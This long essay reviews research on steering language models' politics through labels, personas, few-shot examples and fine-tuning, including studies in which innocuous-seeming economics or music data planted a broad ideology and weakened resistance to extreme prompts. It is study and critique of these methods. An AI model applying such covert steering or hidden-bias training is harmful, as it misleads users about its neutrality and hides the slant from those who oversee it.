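Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, 2025) measured the effect of a label on a much larger scale. They had seven open models answer the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 fictional people, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". They then repeated the test with "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" added to every description. The description was in the user's message rather than the system prompt, and the models could choose only between four degrees of agreement, so they could not refuse.

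Without a label, the personas spread the answers out, but most still fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) each covered between 14% and 35% of the compass, while the three large ones (at least 70 billion) each covered between 37% and 49%.

The labels then moved the average positions as follows, on scales from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian):

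| Model | Left-libertarian label, economic | Left-libertarian label, social | Right-authoritarian label, economic | Right-authoritarian label, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
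| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. It moved the large models about seven points on the social scale, a third of the scale's length. It had a larger effect than the left-libertarian label in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on economics, where the left-libertarian label had the larger effect but moved the model to the right.

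Mistral and Zephyr also moved to the right economically when their label included the words "left leaning". The word "libertarian" may be responsible, because in American usage it usually means someone who wants free markets. A small model might respond to that association and not to the words "left leaning". The researchers could have tested this with a label that said only "left", but they did not try one.

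### Why right-wing labels have larger effects

These results don't necessarily show that models follow right-wing instructions more readily, because a model that starts on the left has less room to move left. On a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), a model that starts at 70 has to move 25 points to get within five points of the left end, but 65 to get within five points of the right end. If it did both, it would have followed the two instructions equally well, yet the right-wing one would appear far more powerful.

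Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, therefore measured both how far models moved and how close they came to the end of the scale. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They replaced the usual system prompt with a description of a persona who was economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, at one of three strengths. Every model answered 70 questions ten times with each persona and ten times with none.

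The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models' overall position by 52 points on average, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. But the left-wing persona brought the models closer to its end of the economic scale, leaving them 7.9 points away, compared with 11.5 for the right-wing persona. On economics, the right-wing persona therefore seems to have caused the larger shift because the models started further from its end of the scale.

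Bućan and colleagues give the same explanation for the social personas, but it fits those results less well. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the models started at about 56. The strongest authoritarian persona moved them down by 50 points, about 90% of the available distance. The libertarian one moved them up by 29 of the available 44 points, or about two-thirds. The models started too near the middle for the available distance to explain all of the difference. The authoritarian persona, which began "Order sanctified, control as salvation", may have been more extreme than the libertarian one.

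Persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic positions and 93% of the variation on a scale from tradition to progress, while model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite extremes, but a model that resisted the instructions would have lowered them. Grok 4.3 was the only model to start slightly right of centre on economics, and it moved about as far as Claude did.

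A stronger prompt did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models gave economic answers that were less left-wing with the most radical left-wing persona than with the middle version. The models might have reached a limit set by their training, or the radical text might have fitted the questions badly.

Personas also changed models' answers on subjects the personas did not mention. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues used personas that specified only views on economics and the power of government. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved all seven models into the traditional half of the scale from tradition to progress, while the other three combinations left them all in the progressive half. The models apparently filled in the missing views from combinations common in their training text. Part of the effect could come from the questionnaire, though, if its questions mix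 the scales.

### Labels, lists of positions and examples

A developer can steer a model's politics by naming an ideology, spelling out its positions (as Gab did for Arya), or giving the model sample answers to imitate. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) compared these methods using 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. For each method, they counted the "yes" answers with a left-wing and a right-wing version of the prompt.

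A label in the system prompt, such as "Answer based on a left ideology", had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. The clear exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Google's small Gemma 2 2B, whose answers shifted on both kinds of question. Adding positions on nine topics, including guns, immigration and health care, made little difference. Few-shot prompting, with four political questions and their answers in the user's message, substantially shifted more of the models, mostly on economic questions. The shifts grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

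Bianchi and colleagues conclude that user prompts worked where system prompts were largely ineffective. Their comparison does not show that the cue's position made the difference, because the user prompts also used sample answers instead of statements. Their own check, which reversed the test questions so that a "yes" counted against freedom instead of for it, casts further doubt on the conclusion. If left-wing examples lead a model to answer "no" to "Should the state stop paying for childcare?", a model that has adopted a left-wing position should answer "yes" to "Should the state pay for childcare?"

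Most of the models failed this check by moving in the wrong direction, as a model would if it had merely become more inclined to say "no". Only Gemma and the two GPT-5 models still moved in the expected political direction. A final test mixed both versions of the questions, gave nine examples and used six languages. GPT-5 mini and nano moved in every language, while most other models showed only limited shifts.

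Even the shifts in the responsive models may be smaller than they look. The average probability of a "yes" changed much less than the number of questions on which "yes" was the more likely answer. A question drops out of that count if its probability of a "yes" falls from 51% to 49%.

Llama 3.3 70B barely moved in English when Bianchi and colleagues gave it nine sample answers, but it moved five to seven points when Bernardelle and colleagues described its persona as a right-leaning authoritarian. The explicit label may be a much stronger cue for this model, though the two studies also used different questions.

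Users can give a model political cues without intending to. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. A model's political answers can therefore depend on the wording of each question as well as on the developer's prompt.

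### Role-play and a changed default

A model that gives conservative answers when told to answer as a conservative is following instructions, and may be role-playing by working out what such a person would say. Its default has changed only if it gives different answers than before when nobody has asked it to play a character. For Arya's users, the distinction makes little practical difference while Gab's prompt is in place, unless the role-play fails on some subjects.

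The models in Bernardelle and colleagues' study appear to have been role-playing. The researchers tried three other wordings of their request on 20,000 of the unlabelled personas. One told the model it was the persona, while another asked which position the persona would most likely take. Averaged over the three wordings, the models' mean positions moved by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and their relative spread across the compass stayed much the same. This suggests that models answer in character in much the same way as they predict someone else's answers.

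The personas also made the models take sides more often. In Bućan and colleagues' tests, the models chose the neutral option for 38% of questions without a persona, but for only 2% with the most radical left-wing persona. This is useful evidence of what a developer can make a model say, but weak evidence of the politics the model would show in other work, especially as the questionnaire forced it to pick an option.

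A more revealing test would give the model a task where its character's opinions are irrelevant, then check whether they affect the result. Tsirtsis and colleagues' rewriting task comes close. The model was supposed to preserve the user's meaning, but a prefix about the model's own political views still changed how it presented the user's views. This could still be obedience, because the model might have interpreted the prefix as a request for slanted edits.

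### Instructions that name no side

If Grok infers a persona from xAI's permission to make "politically incorrect" claims, the effect should depend on what the model associates with people who talk that way. The permission doesn't specify a political direction, as a label such as "conservative" would, and its effect could be strong on one topic and absent on another.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a line of this sort in the prompt for X's "Explain this post" feature, which has Grok give background on a post. One of the prompt's four guidelines tells Grok to remain objective while providing "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". It mentions neither abortion nor conservatism. The researchers gave Grok 4.1 Fast 78 real posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each post five times, collected three claims per run, 1,170 in all,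 and had GPT-5.4 classify them.

With the full prompt, 35% of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts supported the post, compared with more than half of its claims about pro-life posts. The estimated gap was 24 percentage points after allowing for repeated answers to the same posts. The researchers then removed each guideline in turn. Including the line about "based insights" widened the gap by an estimated 20 points (95% credible interval 11 to 28), and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. None of the other three guidelines significantly widened the gap.

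This is good evidence that an instruction can favour one side without naming it. The result is harder to dismiss as role-play because Grok had no assigned political character and only had to give an explanation. But the test covered one topic, and the posts dated from 2016. The guideline combines several ideas, so it is unclear whether "based", "truthful" or the suspicion of mainstream narratives was responsible. Grok could search the web and X, so the guideline may have changed what it looked up as well as what it wrote.

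The same kind of instruction may not always push a model in the same direction. In the New York Times test, Grok's answers on social issues such as abortion mostly moved left after the July 2025 edits, which included an instruction to distrust the media. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and full prompts differed, but they make it risky to assume that an indirect instruction has the same effect as a conservative label, only weaker.

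Neither test directly compared permission to be politically incorrect with the label "conservative". Researchers could do this by asking one model the same economic and social questions under each instruction and with no political instruction. If the permission works like a weaker version of the label, it should move the same answers in the same direction, but less. If it moves answers about taxes to the right and answers about abortion to the left, it is eliciting something other than ordinary conservatism.

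## What does ideological training change that a prompt does not?

Unlike a system prompt, training leaves a political disposition in the model's weights, and that disposition can affect answers on subjects the training did not cover. After researchers fine-tuned models on a few hundred answers about one subject, the models' answers on other subjects changed too.

Prompts can also cause spreading, as Bućan and colleagues showed with persona prompts. To find out what training adds, researchers have to give a model the same political material through training and through a prompt, then compare the results.

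### RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Rozado tried to build its political opposite, RightWingGPT, by fine-tuning Davinci, a closely related OpenAI model, on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers (*Danger in the Machine*, 2023). He curated the answers by hand, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman, and used another model to rephrase the questions and enlarge the dataset. The computing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on tests that Rozado had not used in training.

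This showed that changing a model's politics was cheap, but not that the change would spread to topics outside the training data. Rozado had trained the model on a whole worldview, including traditional families, low taxes, military intervention and tough policing, and the new tests mostly covered the same topics in different words.

For his 2024 study, Rozado built two politically opposed models from GPT-3.5. He trained the new RightWingGPT on 31,848 passages from magazines such as *National Review*, conservative books and right-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages (7.6 million tokens) from sources including *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*. Training the two cost about $2,000, according to the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*.

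Each model moved in the intended direction on the political tests. Rozado trained a third, DepolarizingGPT, on material from a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right, and it ended up closer to the centre. He doesn't report separate results for the magazine text and the synthetic answers. The answers may have mattered more, since they resembled the test questions more closely.

### From one topic to another

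Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested whether a political stance trained on one topic spreads to others. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to about 1,000 questions on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on either the left-leaning or the right-leaning answers for one topic at a time, leaving out any question that touched on the other five.

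GPT-4 labelled the trained models' answers on all six topics as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The researchers turned the labels into a score between −1 and +1:

bias score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

Before training, 4.8% of GPT-3.5's answers on science leaned right and 56.5% leaned left, for a score of −0.517 (the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share). After training on right-leaning answers about race, 40.5% leaned right and 6.0% leaned left, for a score of +0.345. The model's score on science had moved 0.862 to the right, though none of the training examples were about science. Training on right-leaning science answers produced only a slightly larger shift, of 0.944. But those training answers were fairly mild, as GPT-4 classed only 35% of them as right-leaning.

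Training Llama 2 on right-leaning answers about immigration did not move it to the right on every topic. Its answers on guns moved to the left, from −0.057 to −0.252. The share of left-leaning answers on guns stayed at about 52%, but many answers that had leaned right became neutral.

Some of these shifts took very little data. Training Llama 2 on only 100 examples about gender moved its answers on race and the economy in the intended direction, whether the examples leaned left or right. On immigration, 100 left-leaning examples moved its answers clearly, while 100 right-leaning ones made almost no difference. Its answers still shifted substantially when researchers mixed 1,000 political examples into about 52,000 ordinary ones.

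Parts of the method may have exaggerated the shifts. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have been detecting its own partisan phrases. As a check, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet judge answers to the Political Compass Test. GPT-3.5's rightward shifts were still large, between 0.63 and 0.89, but Llama 2's were only 0.03 to 0.34. The published template for collecting answers also included the instruction to "align with a specific political leaning, such as right, left or neutral". The scores may therefore show which side a model picks when told to pick one, rather than how often it takes sides unprompted.

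### Two hundred answers about economics

Chen and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for partisan answers, so their training data was obviously political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data that a company might consider harmless. They studied ideological generalisation, in which a political stance spreads from the narrow topic a model was fine-tuned on to topics absent from the training data.

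The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. They told Claude to write dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moral language about fairness or freedom. For example, one question was about the best way to raise tax revenue, and an economist could defend either the right-leaning or the left-leaning answer. The right-leaning answer is to favour taxes on consumption, because an income tax taxes savings twice. The left-leaning answer is to favour broad taxes on income and wealth, because the people at the top have so much of both.

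They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The training examples contained only questions and answers, without any description of the perspective behind them, and all the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

To see whether the stance had spread, Graham and colleagues asked about ten other areas, including criminal justice, health, history before 1900 and cultural taste. A GPT-4.1 judge scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated:

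shift = mean lean score after fine-tuning − mean lean score before

The model trained on right-leaning answers shifted by an average of −0.186, where negative means rightward, and the one trained on left-leaning answers shifted by +0.168. The original GPT-4.1 scored about 0.58 across the ten areas, so the right-trained model scored roughly 0.39 and the left-trained model roughly 0.75. Both moved in the expected direction in all ten areas. They also moved on everyday subjects such as food and work, though usually less. They hardly moved on questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Their accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

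Three other judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always scored the shifts in the same direction as GPT-4.1, but the sizes differed between judges. GPT-4o scored the left-trained model as shifting more, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored the right-trained model as shifting more, so the scores can't establish whether left-wing or right-wing economics had the stronger effect.

The shift also appeared in 159 forced-choice questions, each offering a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, the right-trained model 42% and the left-trained model 86%. But swapping the order of the two options changed the right-trained model's usual choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model and 4% for the left-trained one. On many questions, the right-trained model's tendency to pick the first option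 evidently affected its choice more than its political training did.

One result suggests that some of the spread has little to do with political reasoning. Graham and colleagues asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork or stirring clockwise or counterclockwise. The original model chose the "right" option 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54% and the left-trained model 42%. The training answers avoided partisan labels, so the model had apparently linked market economics to the political right, and the political right to the direction "right". Choices between east and west, which lack this association, did not change.

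### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

To measure what the training had added, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 some of the same material as a prompt. They put five randomly chosen training examples in the system prompt and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". They repeated this with five different draws. The difference between the two methods is what they call amplification:

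amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

On new questions about economics, prompting produced most of the shift. The right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On other subjects, the two sides differed sharply:

| Area | Right-leaning, fine-tuned | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, fine-tuned | Left-leaning, prompted |
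|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of all ten areas | about −0.2 | about 0 | about +0.2 | about +0.15 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which put both average fine-tuning shifts slightly higher than the headline numbers.

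On criminal justice, for example, the original model scored about 0.65. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered the score by 0.31, to about 0.34, while prompting with right-leaning economics raised it by 0.11, to about 0.76. The amplification is the fine-tuning shift minus the prompting shift, or −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42. It is larger than the fine-tuning shift because the prompt moved the model in the wrong direction.

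Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting reproduces the shift produced by training on the training topic but falls well short on other topics. That is true of the right-leaning examples, but the left-leaning ones reproduced about three-quarters of the average shift on other topics and all of the shift on criminal justice.

GPT-4.1's default lean may explain the difference. The model often hedges, and five opinionated examples in a prompt may lead it to hedge less and give its default opinions, which tend to be left of centre. This would strengthen the effect of left-leaning examples and cancel much of the effect of right-leaning ones. Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music moved it very slightly to the right, but putting five of those answers in a prompt moved it to the left. Prompting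 with five balanced economics answers would test the explanation more directly.

The comparison was also uneven, because the prompt contained five examples, whereas fine-tuning went through all 200 four times. In Bianchi and colleagues' tests, few-shot prompting grew stronger with more examples. At about 150 words each, all 200 answers would total some 30,000 words, which would fit in a single GPT-4.1 prompt. Part of the amplification might disappear if someone tried that, since some of the apparent advantage of changing the weights may come from having more examples.

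The researchers also tried a persona prompt, with text from the instructions that had produced the training answers: "You are an economist whose analytical framework emphasizes market efficiency". GPT-4.1 adopted the academic tone, but its politics changed less, and less coherently, than with the five examples. Other persona prompts can affect more than tone. Explicit labels such as "right leaning authoritarian" have changed large models' politics a lot, but the economist persona is less specific, since an economist who likes markets could hold almost any view on abortion.

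### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models' answers went well beyond economics. When the researchers asked the right-trained model what it thought about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences rather than to continuing discrimination. When they asked the left-trained model to make the best case for violent revolution, it responded that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

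To find out how common such answers were, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts designed to elicit extreme right-wing views and 85 for extreme left-wing views. A judge scored the answers on a scale where 0 means no extreme content and 1 means fully extreme:

| GPT-4.1 version | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
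| Trained on balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning economics can't fully explain the right-trained model's scores. That model was slightly more extreme on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones, and training on balanced answers raised the right-wing score as much as training on right-leaning answers did. Learning to answer in dry academic prose may have made GPT-4.1 less likely to object to offensive premises.

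Such a change would affect the score even if the model did not endorse any view. The judge rated how strongly an answer resisted the extreme view, and the researchers reversed the scale, so a higher score means weaker resistance. An evasive answer or an unexplained refusal scores around 0.5.

Other results suggest that the politics of the training data did matter. When the researchers repeated the right-wing prompts with five answers each instead of three, the right-trained model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29 and the original 0.14. They also rewrote the economics answers in the friendly style of an ordinary chatbot, keeping the arguments the same. The right-leaning model trained on these answers scored 0.29 on right-wing prompts and 0.14 on left-wing ones, while the left-leaning model scored 0.08 and 0.29. Fine-tuning most likely caused both a political shift and a general loss of resistance,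 and the academic style probably made the loss of resistance worse.

### Balanced answers, a smaller model and diluted data

Training on the balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by about 0.05 on average and in all ten areas. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. A simpler explanation may be that the model became more neutral, which would move it to the right because it started left of the midpoint. Its average was about 0.58 before the training and still about 0.53 afterwards.

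On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, the original GPT-4.1 scored −8.38, near the left end. The right-trained model scored −4.00 and the balanced one −3.50, so training on right-leaning answers moved the model no further right than training on balanced ones. Someone who compared the right-trained model only with the original would have attributed the whole change to the right-leaning answers.

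The same problem occurred in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model that the researchers trained on the same answers. Its average shift was −0.039 after training on right-leaning answers and +0.087 after left-leaning ones, but −0.060 after balanced ones. Gemma's small shifts don't prove that it is more resistant than GPT-4.1, because the researchers trained it with a different technique, which adjusts a small set of added weights. The shifts grew when they trained for longer or added more weights.

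Shifts were also small on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions. The researchers scored each model by how closely its answers matched those of Democrats, minus how closely they matched those of Republicans. The original model scored +0.047, the right-trained model +0.008 and the left-trained model +0.072. The range is narrow partly because Democrats and Republicans answer many of the questions similarly. The models shifted mostly on a few topics. The two trained models were 0.24 apart on a 2020 survey about guns, but only 0.01 apart on race in America and on trust in science.

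Graham and colleagues diluted the political data by mixing the 200 economics examples with 200 everyday requests, such as coding questions, that the original GPT-4.1 had answered. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift, at +0.10, and was still significantly to the left of the original in all ten areas. The right-trained model's average shift fell to −0.02, and it remained significantly to the right in only two areas, environment and science.

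The researchers attribute this to the default lean, which right-leaning training has to work against. The everyday answers probably strengthened that resistance because they came from GPT-4.1 itself, so half of the training reinforced the model's existing behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, political examples shifted Llama 2 even when they made up only 2% of the data, but those examples were openly partisan. The share of political examples in a dataset doesn't reliably predict their effect.

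Graham and colleagues' main results come from one fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model per dataset. Their error margins reflect how much the answers varied between test questions, but a second model trained on the same data might have shifted more or less.

### Country music and sports teams

In one experiment, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music that contained no policy, such as "Country every time" when the choice was between country and hip-hop. The model's answers in the ten political areas moved by about −0.22 on average, slightly more than after training on right-leaning economics. A version trained to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop moved by about +0.15. On the Political Compass, the country-music model scored +3.38 on economics and +6.10 on social questions, where the original model had scored below −8 on both. In a German voting quiz, its closest match was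 the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, whereas the original had been closest to the Greens. The country-music model also scored 0.65 on the extreme right-wing prompts, more than double the score of the model trained on right-leaning economics.

However, the data did contain clues about values. For example, the answer to a question about music for children recommended "real songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy". A model could infer a socially conservative persona from that, much as Grok may have inferred one from the instruction to be "based".

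Training data without such clues had a less orderly effect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on about 100 repetitions of the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One version always named a team from the American South and the other a team from a coastal state. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. The models then rated nine political items, such as gay marriage and the Republican Party, from 0 to 9.

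Both models' politics changed, but not as Terry had predicted. Their answers were usually similar, with no clear lean to either side. Both models' answers showed more support for gun rights and abortion than the original model's. The original had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned versions occasionally gave it a 1. The original had given ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, a 5, while the fine-tuned versions often gave it a 0.

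Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. Some of the southern model's explanations defended its rating of 1 for gay marriage, some revised it to 9, and some argued that marriage equality is a human right. The coastal model's explanation for one rating was that "shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry thinks the wider spread of ratings may largely reflect incoherence, or that training on favourite teams may have led the models to express opinions they would normally have withheld.

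Fine-tuning a model on something with no regional or political associations, such as favourite pizza toppings, would help to test these explanations. If its ratings were similarly erratic, the sports teams would be irrelevant. Until then, Terry's result is a reason not to treat every political change after fine-tuning as ideological generalisation, which should have a direction that was absent here. The contrast with the country-music model suggests that training data leads to ideological generalisation only if it reveals something about the speaker's values, and a team's name reveals very little.

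### What carries over to a commercial chatbot

These findings apply most directly to businesses that fine-tune an existing model on a small set of their own examples. In one of the realistic cases Graham and colleagues tested, training GPT-4.1 on 62 practical questions about business and finance moved it by −0.135 or +0.131, depending on the perspective of the answers. In another, 50 workplace answers that emphasised diversity and inclusion moved it by +0.152, about 90% as far as 200 left-leaning economics answers did. One of the workplace answers urged caution about making everyone return to the office, because it would burden carers and disabled employees most. A company could reasonably want its personnel chatbot to give that advice without wanting the chatbot's views on criminal justice to change.

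The effect also doesn't depend on synthetic text. GPT-4.1 moved by −0.07 after training on published explanations from right-leaning think tanks and by +0.11 with explanations from left-leaning ones. These texts were openly political, though, so this is weaker evidence that a stance can spread from harmless material.

The implications for a chatbot such as Grok are less certain. A large developer trains its model on far more examples than these researchers used, and most of them have nothing to do with politics. Diluting the political examples at a ratio of one to one nearly eliminated the rightward shift in GPT-4.1, whereas the shift in Llama 2 persisted at a ratio of about one to fifty. Large developers also train their models with rewards and on step-by-step reasoning, neither of which Graham and colleagues tested.

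The guidance xAI gave its tutors was also broader than these datasets, covering a range of progressive topics. When the training data covers most political subjects, a developer doesn't need the stance to spread to other subjects. The strength of the training matters more, because it has to overcome the model's default lean, and the dilution test suggests that this is harder when moving a model to the right.

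Grok's behaviour is consistent with that difficulty. Grok did not lean right in the Washington Post's test, or in the New York Times's test of the version without editorial instructions. It probably would have if anti-woke training had had a strong, broad effect on the model. But xAI may never have trained Grok very hard in that direction.

Developers of any size could check for unintended changes before releasing a model. Graham and colleagues suggest using few-shot prompting, which takes little compute, to preview the effects of fine-tuning. This would have worked well for the model they fine-tuned on left-leaning economics answers. For the model fine-tuned on right-leaning answers, it would have predicted almost no change outside economics, and a move in the wrong direction on criminal justice. A developer who relied on the preview would have missed most of that model's shift, so there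 is no good substitute for testing the fine-tuned model itself on subjects absent from the training data.

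## Does aiming a model at truth make it politically neutral?

A developer who wants to avoid taking sides might train a model only on facts, or tell it to seek the truth, as Musk says he wants Grok to do. The US government also asks for "truth-seeking" in the models it buys. Whether this makes a model neutral depends on what the term means, and people use it for at least three things:

- Accuracy on settled facts, such as whether vaccines cause autism.
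- Distrust of established sources. A model with this attitude doubts a claim because a newspaper, university or government agency made it, and looks for evidence elsewhere.
- Firm verdicts on value questions that evidence alone can't settle, such as whether the state may execute murderers.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Discounting newspaper reports makes a model more accurate only when the reports are wrong. Accuracy doesn't guarantee balance either. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT made the fewest errors but had the most lopsided neutrality failures.

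### Reward models trained on facts

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for accuracy alone gives a model a political lean. The researchers trained reward models on four datasets of true and false statements: one built from questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, one about science, one based on facts about people and things in Wikipedia, and one of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each training pair had a true statement and a false one, and the model learned to score the true one higher. The researchers used base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which made 12 combinations of model and dataset.

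They then had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with each pair on the same topic and in a similar style. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, although a reward model that had learned only to recognise settled facts should have scored the two sides about the same. The gap usually grew with model size. Three reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences also leaned left.

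The political content that Fulay and colleagues found in the factual datasets does not explain the results above, because they removed it before the training that produced those results. They had searched the datasets for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of the first dataset was political and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change.

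Fulay and colleagues also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might give lower scores to text with those words and so appear to lean left. The researchers trained a very simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. Its scores showed a similar lean on the generated facts but no clear relationship to the larger models' lean on the other three datasets, so the researchers left the cause open.

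Their results by topic narrow it down a little. They estimated a general gap between right-leaning and left-leaning statements and an adjustment for each topic, so that:

gap on a topic = general gap + adjustment for the topic

For labour unions, for example, the truth-trained models' gap is −0.050 − 0.182 = −0.232, where a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns below use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

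| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The gap was one of the smaller ones on climate change, where the science is more settled. If the models leaned left because the facts favour the left, the gap should be wider on climate change than on unions. On the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

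Another possibility is that the models learned to prefer statements that sound as if careful, educated people wrote them, and that such writers lean left in the pretraining text. This would resemble the way GPT-4.1 picked up a broader ideology from dry answers about economics. It would also explain the effect of size, since larger models learn more of these associations. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could train the same models to prefer the false statements. If the models' politics then moved right, the truth labels would be responsible, but if they still leaned left, the lean would have to come from pretraining or from the way GPT-3.5 had worded the political statements.

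### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff cites this experiment in support of a much stronger claim, that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and prejudice, and these goals match progressive values.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence or the consensus of experts. Rejecting that consensus on climate change or vaccines is more common on the far right.
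4. A model that is both harmless and honest will therefore agree with the left more often.
5. Making it neutral would mean tolerating harm or treating false claims as equal to true ones, so researchers who complain about left-wing bias are arguing against safety training.

Hagendorff supports the link between harmlessness and the left by citing studies that associate left-leaning people with openness and reflective thinking, and others that associate left-led governments with lower military spending, less inequality and better public health.

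The step about honesty is right about particular facts. A model that accepts climate science will seem biased to people who reject it, and it can't satisfy them without becoming less accurate. But this doesn't mean an accurate model will lean to one side overall, because the result depends on which topics are tested. Questions about climate change and vaccines will mostly reveal errors that are popular on the right, while questions about rent control and nuclear power might reveal more that are popular on the left.

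Datasets built from fact-checks have this problem too, because somebody chose which claims to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 15 years of checks by the American fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes, and found asymmetries in which false statements about political elites the two organisations picked up. The researchers also had to judge where to draw the line between true and false, and they counted claims rated "half true" as false.

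Fulay and colleagues' experiment is also weaker support than Hagendorff suggests. Hagendorff thinks truth training probably moved the models left because the left accepts the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health. But Fulay's team had removed the climate questions they found, and the models' leftward lean was not especially strong on climate.

The step about harmlessness has a bigger problem, because it treats disputed values as facts about harm. Lower military spending prevents harm only if it doesn't invite an attack. Whether inequality is a harm in itself, or only when it leaves people poor, is a question of political philosophy. Each side of the abortion debate believes it is preventing a serious harm. A developer has to decide whose harm counts before a model can apply "be harmless" to these questions, and that decision is political.

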